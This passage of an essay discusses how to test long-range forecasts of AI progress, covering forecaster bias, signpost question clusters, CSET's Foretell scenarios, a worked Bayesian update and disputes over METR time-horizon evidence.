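A tally of forecasts that AI has overtaken is biased, though, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline, but one that is too high can't. A better test is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 169 participants, in which 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

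The bias doesn't appear in every measure or every group. In a survey of predictions for 2025 that the AI Futures Project analysed with Epoch AI and others, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents expected about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

### Signposts that resolve soon

People can start checking scenarios before 2050 by asking what would happen earlier in each one. In the Foreign Affairs essay *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) suggest connecting long-range scenarios to "question clusters", groups of short-term questions whose answers indicate which future is emerging. They note that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing about events three to five years away, so the questions have to resolve sooner than that.

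Each question should pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI transform software?" fails this test, while "Will METR report an 80% time horizon above eight hours by 31 December 2027?" comes much closer to passing.

Scoblic and Tetlock use four RAND scenarios for China in 2050 as an example. Signs of a "triumphant" China would include control of Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and economic growth above 10% in 2023. Taiwan kept the island, and China's economy grew by about 5%. But Scoblic and Tetlock don't say how likely these signs were in each scenario, so a reader can't work out how much less likely a triumphant China has become. Nearly everyone would have expected neither sign to appear in any of the four scenarios.

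Choosing good signs is difficult. The essay mentions a study of almost two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often poor judges of which events would matter to history. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing method CRISPR, whose discoverers later won a Nobel Prize. A varied cluster of signs helps because an analyst who overweights one has others to set against it.

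CSET tried a version of the idea in 2020 with a project called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tension between the United States and China rises and the AI industry booms. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and tension falls. In "Domestic & Securitized", tension rises and the industry declines. CSET broke the scenarios into trends, found measurements for each trend, and asked roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict them.

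They then compared the crowd's forecast with a projection from past data. The crowd forecast $505 billion in trade between the US and China in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a "trend departure" of 0.9. Four such measurements averaged 0.6 in the direction of higher tension, so the project considered the two tense scenarios more likely.

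The result depended on not averaging the trends for each scenario. The largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote work in software, a sign of "Virtually Integrated". If the project had averaged the trends, counting opposite movements as negative, that scenario would have come first with about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and −0.9 for "Domestic & Securitized". Page and his colleagues avoided this second average because it would have magnified errors in the choice and weighting of signs. A trend departure measures how surprising a change is, but a very surprising change may be almost as likely in one scenario as in another.

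The crowd can also be wrong about the signs. Trade between the two countries exceeded $650 billion in 2021, which was close to the historical projection but about $150 billion above the crowd's forecast.

### What a sign implies

Bayes' rule says how much a sign should change the weights. Suppose Clara gives rapid, moderate and slow progress 30%, 40% and 30%. The sign is that AI completes a set of software projects, each several weeks long, by the end of next year. She thinks this has an 80% chance if progress is rapid, 40% if it is moderate and 10% if it is slow. Multiplying each weight by the chance of the sign gives 0.24, 0.16 and 0.03, which add up to 0.43. If the sign appears, she divides each by 0.43:

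rapid: 0.24 / 0.43 = 56%; moderate: 0.16 / 0.43 = 37%; slow: 0.03 / 0.43 = 7%

If the sign doesn't appear, the weights become 11%, 42% and 47%. Beforehand, Clara gives the sign a 43% chance of appearing, so her expected weight on rapid progress is 0.43 × 56% + 0.57 × 11%, or about 30%, the same as her starting weight. This follows the rule that people shouldn't expect their own revisions to go up or down on average.

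She can also update before the deadline. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that the sign will appear from 43% to 60%, and she accepts it without changing her mind about what the sign would mean, her weight on rapid progress rises to 38%. Scoblic and Tetlock consider such early warnings the main advantage over waiting for the event itself.

Dan starts with the same weights, but he thinks the projects will be much tidier than real work and that AI could complete them even if its overall progress is slow.

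| Scenario | Weight before, for both | Clara: chance of the sign | Clara: weight after | Dan: chance of the sign | Dan: weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 30% | 80% | 56% | 50% | 35% |
| Moderate | 40% | 40% | 37% | 40% | 37% |
| Slow | 30% | 10% | 7% | 40% | 28% |

Clara and Dan accept the same scenarios, give them the same weights and give the sign the same overall probability, 43%, but they draw very different conclusions when the sign appears. A survey of only their weights and their forecasts of the sign would find no disagreement. To find it, the survey would also need their estimates of how likely the sign is under each scenario. The best time to collect these is before the sign appears, when neither knows which answer would suit their views.

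The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons are a poor guide to real work, because the tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of research tasks that AI completed with 80% success. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart implied. This data is closer than METR's tests to what the forecasts predict, but it covers only four months. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even if its abilities were growing quickly.

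A test of "research taste", the judgement needed to design experiments and interpret their results, has also changed some people's forecasts more than others'. In P-Zero Research's test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, brought forward his forecast for AI that can fully improve itself, from 2028 to 2027, partly because of this test. The test doesn't cover the choice of which problem to study, so someone who thinks that choice is the hard part of research would change their forecast less. Earlier results from P-Zero led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, while Kokotajlo kept his because it was already higher.
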